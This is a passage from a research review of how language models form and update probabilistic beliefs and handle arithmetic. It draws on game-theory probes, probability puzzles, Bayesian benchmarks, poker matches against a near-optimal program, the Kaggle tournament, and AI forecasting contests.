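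One reason is a bias toward the letter A that is unrelated to beliefs or arithmetic. When A was the better action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, the probability of B varied widely. The bias stayed with the letter when the researchers switched the order of the actions.

The researchers tested the link more directly by shifting the activations along the direction that the probe had found. In the matrix games, this moved the models' play towards the strategy that would fit the new belief in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but did not consistently improve them. The models can also play well without a clear belief about the opponent's type. When the prompt gave only payoffs and the type was hardest to read,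 Llama chose the best action 94% of the time.

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) similarly found that models fall back on their own rules of thumb as games become more complex. Newer models are better at acting on their beliefs in simple games. In 8.5% of games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini could have gained by acting on its stated belief. This rose to 28.1% in games with three actions.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) compared language models' stated beliefs with their moves at every decision in five small games, including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. They tested Qwen, OLMo and Mistral models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. They used an algorithm called CFR+ to compute nearly optimal play for each game. From this they calculated the correct belief about an opponent who plays that way, and the best move given whatever belief the model had stated.

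On average, 25% to 29% of the probability in a model's stated belief would have had to move to match the reference. That is closer than giving every possibility the same probability (about 35%), but further off than keeping the starting probabilities without updating them (17% to 23%). As in Ilanyan and Jain's poker games, the models changed their beliefs in ways that did not follow the evidence.

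Where the models' moves varied with the situation, Qwen chose a best response to its own stated belief 19 percentage points more often than random play would, and Mistral 17 points more often. OLMo did so 4 points less often. The prompts could explain the mismatch between beliefs and moves, because the question about beliefs specified an opponent whom nobody can exploit, while the request for a move did not describe the opponent. A model's stated belief and its move may therefore have concerned different opponents.

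The reference belief has a similar weakness. One of the four opponents always bets, so its bets carry no information about its cards, but the reference belief is calculated as if they did. When Kingston and colleagues gave the models a record of earlier hands, the models' stated beliefs moved further from the reference. The models may have reasoned worse with longer prompts, or they may have begun to learn how their opponents really played.

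*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports a large gap between confidence and accuracy in a form of chess where each player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given a probability above 0.5 of being royal, and only one of them was.

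Arithmetic errors can hardly explain this result. As Joshi points out, players capture pieces that are open to capture, and such pieces are less likely to be the royal one. The model may not have accounted for an opponent's reluctance to expose its most important piece. This model is not typical, since another benchmark had found it to be the worst calibrated of 15. Four other setups showed a weaker form of the pattern, with only 8 to 24 such captures each. A model with these beliefs can still win, so match results alone would not reveal them.

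### Familiar problems in new words

Probability puzzles show whether a model can use the details of a situation when the calculation is easy. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models 50 textbook problems and 20 puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Each model answered with and without written working. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook problems and 59% on the puzzles. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking had the best score on the puzzles, at 84%.

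The researchers also compared famous puzzles with versions that had the same structure but a different story. Accuracy was more than 20% lower on the new versions on average, with most of the drop among models that did not write out their working. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzle, so the true effect of familiarity may be larger. However, the comparison used only a small number of puzzles.

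In one case they changed the answer too. The original is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize, and the contestant should switch. In the new version the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door with a sheep at random and reveals the ordinary one.

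If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. The chance of that was one half if the door hides the car, and zero if it hides the ordinary sheep. These three possibilities were equally likely at the start, so the contestant has the valuable sheep with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ½), or two thirds, and should not switch. Several models still recommended switching. The calculation is trivial, so they probably repeated the well-known answer without using the new details.

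Misleading hints also lowered accuracy, by 11% when the prompt included a wrong answer and by 34% when it included another model's plausible but wrong explanation. Having the model write out its working did not clearly prevent this. In games where opponents can talk, a persuasive false argument may therefore shift a model's belief even when the evidence has not changed.

How a researcher asks for the probability also affects the result. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts a multiple-choice question about the sum of two dice with a model's next-token probabilities after "The sum of their faces is equal to". The most likely sum is 7, but these probabilities could favour unlikely outcomes.

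### Separating the causes

A researcher can rule out a wrong model of the opponent by putting every relevant probability in the prompt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) does this with an invented world of eight protein classes. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and the chances of each experimental result, and the language model must state its belief after up to six experiments.

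Without written reasoning, all five open models tested were inaccurate. The newer ones often picked the right protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had seen. They set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were in calculation. When the problem had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but sometimes made up the output. It stopped doing this when it could run code.

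Dai and colleagues found that similar models predict hidden Markov sequences well in a single forward pass. The poor results without reasoning seem to conflict with this finding, but the tasks differ. A model that predicts letters can learn the pattern from many examples and never has to calculate with written numbers. The protein task requires such calculation, so weak arithmetic can seriously hurt performance.

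In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested how far seven recent models go wrong when they have to supply the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a news source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to a report being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if not. It should give the report a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.78. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer about the report with the calculated one.

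The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. All seven models were nearly exact on most problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest when the evidence was given in words such as "usually" and the claim had several linked parts. Some of the inconsistency came from wording. Potash worded some questions in three ways and found that GLM 5.3's gaps mostly averaged out, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's persisted.

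Consistent beliefs can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the truth by 0.34 in log-odds on average, about four times its inconsistency. An error of that size is roughly eight percentage points for a probability near one half. Since the models solved the fully specified problems almost exactly, most of this error must come from misjudging what the evidence means.

Coin flips help to separate a bad starting belief from bad updating. By Bayes' rule, an observer who starts with no view about a coin and sees eight heads in ten flips should give heads a probability of 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models often start with a biased expectation but then broadly follow Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable result with seven Llama and Qwen models. They updated in the right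 direction, but small models usually updated too little and large ones often too much.

The question put to the model may explain some of the overshooting. Samanta and colleagues asked the model to predict the next flip and treated the probability it gave to "heads" as its belief. A model that gives its best guess would put nearly all the probability on heads, even if it believed the coin lands heads only 75% of the time.

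In another of their tests, a model was given a viewer's film ratings, inferred which of four types the viewer belonged to, and predicted the rating of a new film. Larger models were better at inferring the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The comparison with the Bayesian reference was slightly unfair, because the reference had the full distribution of ratings for each type while the models had only the averages. Even so, asking for both the hidden type and the rating shows that a model can infer the type well and still predict the rating poorly.

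A similar design would work for poker. A researcher could ask the model for the chance of a strong hand before and after the bet, and for the chance of a bet with each kind of hand. In the example at the start, if the model's answers are 10% for how often weak hands bet and 0.69 for the final chance of a strong hand, the update is correct but the betting rate is wrong. If they are 30% and 0.75, the update leaves out the counts. Repeating the test with the opponent's true betting rates in the prompt would show how much of the error disappears.

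Filbry and colleagues used this kind of check in a game of twenty questions about animals. They compared each model's belief with the belief implied by its own answers about how well each animal fitted the clues. Without reasoning, the models' beliefs soon drifted from the implied ones, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

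## Results of poker matches and forecasting contests

Most public comparisons of language models at poker report how many chips each model won, but not its estimates of the hidden cards. The scores' reliability even as a measure of skill depends on how many hands the models played and how the testers corrected for luck.

### Luck and how to correct for it

In two-player poker, the players take turns posting two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind. The usual measure of success is big blinds won per 100 hands, or bb/100. According to *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, strong professionals win about 5 bb/100. A player who folds every hand loses at most 75 bb/100, because the small blind is half the big blind.

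Suppose the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds. After n hands, luck typically shifts the measured win rate by

100 × 10 ÷ √n

This quantity, the standard error, is 14 bb/100 after 5,000 hands, nearly three times a strong professional's win rate. Reducing it to 2.5 bb/100, half of that win rate, takes 160,000 hands.

A method called AIVAT removes much of the luck from poker scores. In a simple case, both players have bet 100 big blinds with one card still to come, and a model has an 80% chance of winning. Its expected result is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or a gain of 60. If the model loses, its raw score is a loss of 100, but its corrected score is still a gain of 60.

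AIVAT makes similar corrections throughout the hand, for the deal and for the random choices of an opponent whose strategy the testers know. It also averages over all the cards this opponent could have held, not only the pair it held. The corrections average zero in the long run, so they favour neither player. They cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduces the number of hands needed roughly tenfold.

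### Playing a near-optimal program

In March 2026, GTO Wizard, which makes poker study software, used AIVAT to test language models against its own program. The program's strategy is close to a Nash equilibrium, so opponents can at best expect to break even. Each model played 5,000 hands without tools, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The table's figures are in bb/100.

| Model | Luck-adjusted result | Standard error | Raw result |
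|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | −44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | −24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 |
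| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | −58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | −159.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | −190.2 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished their matches with more chips than the program but played worse than it did. Averaging over the program's possible cards reduced GPT-5.4's gain from 29.1 to 5.5. Subtracting a further 9.6 for favourable cards and 13.8 for favourable choices by the program leaves a loss of 17.8. Without these corrections, a 5,000-hand match would have suggested that the two language models could beat one of the strongest poker programs in the world.

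The first five entries are too close together to rank. They also lose at about the same rate as Slumbot, the program that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. GTO Wizard's program beat Slumbot by 19.4 bb/100 in a 2022 match. The comparison is rough because GTO Wizard's program may have changed since then.

A program that always folds lost 64.6 bb/100, less than half as much as GPT-4, without modeling its opponent. A very bad score can therefore come from betting too much on weak hands, regardless of the player's beliefs about its opponent.

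*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports later results against the same program. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. The researchers then added guidance from experienced players. Before each decision, ordinary software identifies the type of hand the model holds and what the betting so far suggests, then gives the model the relevant advice and rules out unreasonable actions. GPT-5.5's loss fell to 5.7 and Claude Opus 4.7's to 8.7, though the Claude figure is very uncertain.

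Some of that advice concerns what an opponent is likely to hold. For example, an opponent who calls two bets and then checks probably doesn't have a very strong hand, since a player with one would usually have raised earlier. But the software also reads the cards for the model and supplies tables of good opening moves, so the smaller losses do not by themselves show that the models' main weakness was their beliefs about opponents' hands.

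### Misread cards and predictable bets

Some mistakes involve visible cards. GPT-4 held a king and a four when the shared cards were 2, 6, 5, 5 and 5, and it described them as five of a kind, which is impossible with one deck. Claude Opus 4.5 misread the shared cards in one hand as containing two kings when there was only one. In an example that Li and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, and the shared cards were 5, 4, 3, 4 and 3. This gave it a full house, but it described its cards as a king and a queen that made nothing.

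GPT-5.3, the best model in the March test, mistook the suits of its cards in about 2% of hands, usually from the start of the hand through to the end. For these mistakes to explain its whole loss of 16 big blinds per hundred hands, the model would have to lose an average of 8 big blinds on each misread hand because of the error. Confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits rarely loses that much. GTO Wizard's researchers also think that misreadings explain only part of the loss.

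Another part comes from predictable betting. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again with only its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An opponent who noticed this would know from the second raise that GPT-5.3 held excellent cards. To avoid revealing this, a player has to consider what their bets lead the opponent to believe.

The test can miss this weakness because GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. Similarly, a model can be much easier to exploit than its losses against a fixed program suggest.

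### The Kaggle tournament

In February 2026, Kaggle, a Google platform for data-science competitions, held a poker tournament in its Game Arena. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the top eight models on the leaderboard would play down to a final over three days of livestreams. The ranking is based on a separate and much larger round-robin, in which each of ten models played 20,000 two-player hands against each of the others, for a total of 900,000 hands (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*).

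Dealing every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats swapped the second time, reduced the effect of luck. A model that received good cards in the first run played against them in the second. Some luck remains because the models' decisions can differ between the two runs.

| Model | Result (bb/100) | Hands in which it chose to bet or call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 89% |
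| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90% |

GPT-5.2's lead is too large to be luck, and it won more than half of its matches against every opponent. The order of the two Claude models is less certain.

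These scores depend on who else took part. Players win only what others lose, so the ten results add up to zero, and GPT-5 mini accounts for about two thirds of the losses. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Grok 4 might have finished lower if GPT-5 mini had not taken part.

Grok 4 lost twice as much as Gemini 3 Pro against GTO Wizard's program, but in the Kaggle tournament Grok 4 won and Gemini 3 Pro lost. Their playing styles may explain the difference. When the opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 raised again 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only 6% of the time and folded 44% of the time. Aggressive play works against players who fold too easily but does badly against a near-optimal program. The rules also differed, since players in the Kaggle tournament started each hand with 100 big blinds instead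 of 200.

The Kaggle format gave the models unusually good evidence about their opponents. They played in blocks of 100 hands, and each prompt contained the full record of the block so far. Both players' cards were revealed after every hand, even when one had folded. A model could therefore count how often an opponent bet with weak cards, which it needs to know to interpret the next bet. The total winnings do not show whether the models did this. A model that learned from the record should do better late in a block than early, unless its opponent was learning just as fast.

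Game Arena also includes Werewolf, another game with hidden information, in which eight players talk and vote to find the two who are secretly werewolves. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the best ratings over about 31,000 games, but they finished eighth and sixth in poker. GPT-5 mini came last in both. The difference between the rankings suggests that success in such games doesn't depend on a single general ability to form beliefs. But Werewolf also rewards persuasion and lying, so the difference doesn't show that the Gemini models formed better beliefs in one game than in the other.

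### Contests with few hands

PokerBattle, which the developer Max Pavlov ran in 2025, shows how little a short match can settle. According to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*, nine models, each starting with $100,000 in play money, played 3,799 hands over five days. The big blind was $20. FeedBagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results* gives the final sums as $136,691 for o3, $133,641 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128,796 for Grok.

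o3 won about 48 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude won about 44. If the standard deviation was again 10 big blinds per hand, the standard error of each result is 16 big blinds per 100 hands, four times the gap between them. o3 finished only 153 big blinds ahead of Claude, so a single pot could have changed the winner. If o3 had lost a two-player pot that it won, and each player had put in 80 big blinds, it would have finished 160 big blinds lower.

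The contest does support a difference between the top and the bottom of the table. Llama 4 lost its entire 5,000 big blinds, far more than bad luck would normally explain. It is less clear whether o3's profit was more than luck. The profit is three standard errors above zero if the standard deviation was 10 big blinds, but only one and a half if the standard deviation was 20, which is possible when players have a lot of money to bet.

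For comparison, the University of Alberta's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* describes a 2007 match between two human professionals and a set of programs called Polaris. They played 3,990 hands with mirrored cards, in a form of poker that caps the size of each bet. The humans finished $395 ahead, but the university found no statistically significant difference in skill, even though both features reduce luck.

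TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most models in PokerBattle played well but struggled with bluffing, position and basic maths. tbreak lists pot odds, the main calculation in poker, among the problems. If the pot holds $100 and an opponent bets $50, the player must pay $50 for a chance to win $150, so calling breaks even when the chance of winning is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%.

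A small error in the player's belief matters little here. If the true chance is 23% and the player thinks it is 26%, they make a call that loses $4 on average. If they misjudge how often this opponent bluffs and think the chance is 60%, they could raise and lose far more.

*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) had seven models play 1,000 hands at one table, in 50 sessions of 20 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 chips (95% confidence interval 6,720 to 26,351). Kimi K2 clearly lost. The results of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-max and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too close to rank.

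The researchers also scored each model on nine aspects of play, and Claude's average score ranked only fifth. Grok 4 had the highest score for reading opponents, 0.46 out of 1. Half of this score measures how much a model's actions vary between opponents. For the other half, language models rated how specific its comments about opponents were. A model could therefore score well by making detailed but false claims about its opponents and acting on them.

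In another test, Singla and colleagues gave three models notes from earlier sessions. GPT-5.4 won about 115 more chips per session with the notes than without them, while Kimi K2 won 109 fewer. They suggest that GPT uses the notes as helpful prior information, whereas Kimi relies on them too heavily and adjusts too little to new evidence. Each comparison used only ten pairs of sessions, so chance could explain both differences.

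Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a larger contest than Kaggle's, produced a different ranking. In it, 17 models played 20,000 hands at a full ten-seat table. GPT-5.2 again came first, but only marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which had finished sixth and ninth in the Kaggle tournament.

### Scoring decisions instead of chips

Researchers can remove the effect of luck by comparing single decisions with near-optimal ones. *PokerBench*, which Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues published in 2025, contains 11,000 poker situations with near-optimal answers. GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and several Llama and Gemma models all fell short of optimal play. Further training on such situations improved them markedly, and models with higher scores also won more when they played each other. But a model can learn to raise with a certain hand without forming any belief about the opponent, so even a perfect score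 would not show how it chose.

Nate Silver, a statistician and poker player, reached a blunter verdict that year in Silver Bulletin's *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*. He asked ChatGPT to narrate a hand at a $5/$10 table with an extra forced bet of $25, invent a name and backstory for each player, and deal the cards randomly and honestly. This is harder than playing one seat because the model has to invent hidden cards for every player, keep them fixed, prevent each player from acting on the others' cards, and add up the pot, which starts at $40. Unless it writes the hidden cards down, it faces the same problem as Gemini in the number-guessing game of the first section. A badly played hand here is therefore weak evidence about how the model would judge an opponent's cards in a real game.

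*Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, describes another kind of contest, in which models write poker programs that then play each other. The contest therefore tests the models' programming as well as their knowledge of poker.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests test beliefs more directly, because they score the stated probability. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Stating the true probability gives the best average score, as it does in next-token training.

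Small errors in calculation hardly affect the Brier score. If the evidence supports 0.56 and a forecaster says 0.53, the expected score worsens by 0.03², or 0.0009. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, had 0.081. Producing that gap of 0.02 would take errors of about 0.14 on every question, which are more likely to come from misjudging the evidence than from rounding.

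AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in 2026 for the institute's own test. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines on the forecasting site Metaculus. Agence France-Presse reported in October that no AI system had won it before. In the spring edition, a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had ranked 33rd among 1,130 human forecasters.

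Metaculus also compares bots with professionals on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, it had ten professionals answer 96 of the 348 questions in its bot tournament, and the professionals scored well above the bots. In spring 2026, professionals answered 99 of 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the ten best bots nearly matched them. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in 2025.

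These results count against the claim that language models cannot produce reliable probabilities about things they can't observe. But a good forecasting score does not always require much inference. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current prediction-market price, which already reflects many people's judgement. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters, human and AI, did worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

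The winning systems also do more than take one answer from a single language model. Bots can search the news, and the makers of successful ones told Metaculus that combining several forecasts helps. If ten forecasts have independent errors of similar size, averaging them cuts the error to about a third. In the poker tests, the models chose each move in one answer, without searches or other tools.

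Extra time has limited value in poker because it doesn't give the player new evidence. The Kaggle tournament allowed an hour for each move, and GPT-5.4 took more than seven minutes per hand on average against GTO Wizard's program. A forecaster, by contrast, can use extra time to look for a company's latest sales figures or the result of a similar event.

Poker opponents also choose their bets partly to hide their cards, whereas Tesla does not choose its deliveries to mislead forecasters. A poker player has to interpret a series of bets, each of which changes which hands are still likely when the next one comes. A forecaster can often start from the frequency of similar past events and adjust once for recent news.

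Most forecasting questions do not test whether a belief changes correctly as evidence arrives. Metaculus does not require bots to update their forecasts in its regular FutureEval tournaments, so one good estimate per question is enough. Its Market Pulse tournament does require continuous updates, but each question has only one outcome, so nobody can calculate the correct probability after each piece of news, as researchers can for a hidden Markov model or a poker opponent whose strategy they know.

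## What written working, code and extra training change

Researchers have tried several ways to improve arithmetic and belief tracking, and the results are evidence about why models fail at these tasks. If a method improves only one of the two, the failures probably have different causes. Improvement in both makes a shared cause only slightly more likely, because written working helps with almost any task that takes many steps and so could fix two unrelated faults.

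### Smaller steps and labelled digits

Raju and Netrapalli compared two forms of written working by having Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply 7,869 by longer numbers under two prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the model had to multiply the longer number by each digit of 7,869 and then add the results. With the second, it had to turn both numbers into polynomials, which labels every digit with its place.

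For 34 × 25, the model writes P0 = 4, P1 = 3, Q0 = 5 and Q1 = 2. It then adds the products whose labels have the same sum:

- R0 = 4 × 5 = 20
- R1 = 4 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 23
- R2 = 3 × 2 = 6

The last step is carrying. The 20 gives a ones digit of 0 and a carry of 2. Adding that 2 to 23 gives 25, so the tens digit is 5 and another 2 is carried. Then 6 + 2 = 8, so the answer is 850.

The polynomial prompt cut the fitted noise parameter r from 0.0220 to 0.0038. For a ten-digit number, the fitted formula predicts that Flash would be about 32% accurate with the ordinary prompt and about 97% accurate with the polynomial prompt. It predicts about 72% accuracy for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt.

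Raju and Netrapalli think the labels help attention pick out the right digit among many similar ones. Labels should also prevent the misalignments that were common in long additions. But the polynomial prompt differs in other ways: it splits the work into smaller sums, postpones the carries and includes two warnings to check an error-prone step. The experiment does not show which of these changes mattered, and it covered only one model.

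Written working can still fail when one step is too large. Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, trained very small, six-layer transformers to write out their working. For 983 × 43, one correctly wrote all six partial products: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The network could add two numbers of up to three digits with more than 90% accuracy, but the format required it to add all six partial products without writing any subtotals. Kasliwal suggests adding them two at a time, but did not test this.

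Changing the steps did help with division. The network now found the quotient one digit at a time, as in school long division, instead of having to guess large parts of it. Accuracy rose from 4% to 56% on a test with only 25 divisions. In a larger test, the network got 86.7% of divisions by a single digit right, but only 9.4% of divisions by two-digit numbers. Kasliwal also changed the order of the training material and trained each network only once, so the new format may not account for the whole gain.

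A written belief update could fail in the same way as the multiplication. If a model lists a weight for each of an opponent's 1,225 possible hands and then has to write the total in one step, the total can still be wrong even if every weight is correct. Grouping the hands first would leave only a few numbers to add.

Written steps also remove small errors. Raju and Netrapalli point out that an inaccuracy in the activations disappears if the network still writes the right token. A model that writes down a belief of 0.56 passes on exactly 0.56 despite small noise in its activations, though it loses any further digits.

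### Written counts and the weight of evidence

Two people can agree that a coin will probably land heads and still react differently to new flips. Suppose one has seen 48 heads in 64 flips and the other 12 heads in 16. If neither had a view about the coin beforehand, Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.74 and 0.72 that the next flip is heads. If the next 16 flips include only four heads, the first person's probability falls to 0.65 and the second's to 0.50.

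In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure how much evidence a language model's belief is worth. They gave nine open models either a list of 64 flips or a summary of the counts, then added 16 new flips. They used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new flips its old belief was worth. An ideal observer's belief would be worth 64 flips in both cases.

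| Form of the old evidence | Worth without written reasoning | Worth with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List of 64 flips | 20 to 53 flips | 58 to 67 flips |
| Summary of the counts | 9 to 151 flips | 58 to 67 flips |

The second column covers all nine models and two ways of asking the question, while the third covers three of the models. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones when they answered immediately. When they reasoned in writing, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total.

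Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep no running count of the evidence and instead re-estimate it from the text each time. This fits the results from repeated matrix games, where the models' updates lost coherence as the record grew. Written working fixes the problem by putting the count in the text, much as it does with the carry in long addition. In both tasks, it supplies an intermediate result that the model had failed to keep or use. Among the experiments on written working, this is the best evidence that the two kinds of error share a cause.

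The repair makes the belief depend on the model's counting. When a model miscounted the flips, it used the wrong count in its answer. The resulting error is limited, since a model that counts 45 heads instead of 48 in 64 flips has a belief of 0.70 instead of 0.74.

In the protein problems of Filbry and colleagues, written reasoning had brought the models' beliefs close to the exact answer. The models also chose which experiment to run next, so an inaccurate belief could lead to an uninformative experiment. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout, but the models often wrote thousands of tokens rechecking an answer that was already correct.

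A model's beliefs are also more consistent when its earlier answers are in its context. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes that cannot both happen. Someone could sell it a bet on each outcome for a total of 1.10 and never pay out more than 1. Filbry and colleagues looked for such contradictions in forecasts of real events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most combinations of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half the cases. When they asked related questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

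### What code repairs

Bie and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro their 10,000 additions with the option of running code. It usually wrote a short Python script, and it was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew. It still made some errors, either because it ran no code or because it miscopied the result. Bie and colleagues do not report how often each happened.

A model that uses code to add hundred-digit numbers still has to copy the digits, and it can make the same kinds of errors in copying as in long addition. Beliefs are expressed as probabilities with only two or three digits to copy, so the more serious risk there is that the model fails to identify the problem as one that needs calculation.

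Code can also carry out belief updates that are too hard to do in writing. In the harder version of the protein problems, experimental results depend on hidden attributes of each protein. To find the probability of a result for a given protein, the model has to average over every possible combination of attributes, and no exact formula exists. A program can approximate this average by drawing thousands of random combinations and averaging the probability across them. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run such a program instead of making up the program's output, its beliefs came close to the correct ones, and it identified proteins as well as the ideal agent.

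Code therefore fixed both arithmetic and belief updating in these tests. The two may still have failed for different reasons, because a program replaces the model's calculation whatever was wrong with it. The protein prompts also stated every hypothesis and probability, so only the calculation was left to do.

In the Husky Hold'em contest run by Kumar and colleagues, language models wrote and revised poker programs in five stages before a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first. The best models tended to write balanced or aggressive programs, while the weaker models wrote more defensive ones. Every program could add and multiply correctly, so the differences in their results must come from luck, programming mistakes and the models' ideas about how to play.

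### A poker hand with a calculator

Suppose a player holds the king and queen of hearts. The five shared cards are the king and nine of spades, the seven of clubs, the four of diamonds and the two of hearts. The pot holds $100, there are no more cards to deal, and the only opponent bets $100. The player can call or fold.

A program can list all 990 pairs of cards the opponent might hold and compare each with the player's pair of kings. It finds that 105 pairs beat the player, 6 tie and 879 lose. It can also work out that calling costs $100 for a chance to win $200, so the player needs to win more than a third of the time.

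These counts are exact, but they do not take the bet into account. To include it, the player has to estimate how often this opponent would bet with each hand. Suppose the opponent bets with 70% of the hands that beat the player, and all 990 pairs were equally likely before the bet. The table shows how the result depends on how often the opponent bets with the other 885 hands. For simplicity, it counts a tie as a win.

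| Share of the other hands that bet | Weight of better hands | Weight of other hands | Chance that the player wins | Average result of a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 × 0.7 = 73.5 | 885 × 0.10 = 88.5 | 55% | +$64 |
| 5% | 73.5 | 885 × 0.05 = 44.3 | 38% | +$13 |
| 2% | 73.5 | 885 × 0.02 = 17.7 | 19% | −$42 |

A calculator gets every number in the last three columns right once the player has filled in the first. If the player did the sums by hand and got 40% instead of 38%, calling would still be correct. If they assumed the opponent bets with 5% of weaker hands when the true figure is 2%, they would make a losing call even with perfect arithmetic.

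As well as a betting rate, the calculation assumes that the 990 pairs are equally likely, which is inaccurate because the opponent has made decisions earlier in the hand. A single betting rate for all 885 hands is also crude, because players tend to bluff more with some weak hands, such as two spades that failed to make a flush, than with others.

A solver, a program that calculates near-optimal strategies, can supply a separate rate for every hand. But those are the rates of an opponent who plays almost perfectly, and this opponent may not play that well. A program could instead estimate the rates from earlier hands, but someone would still have to decide which of those hands were similar enough to count.

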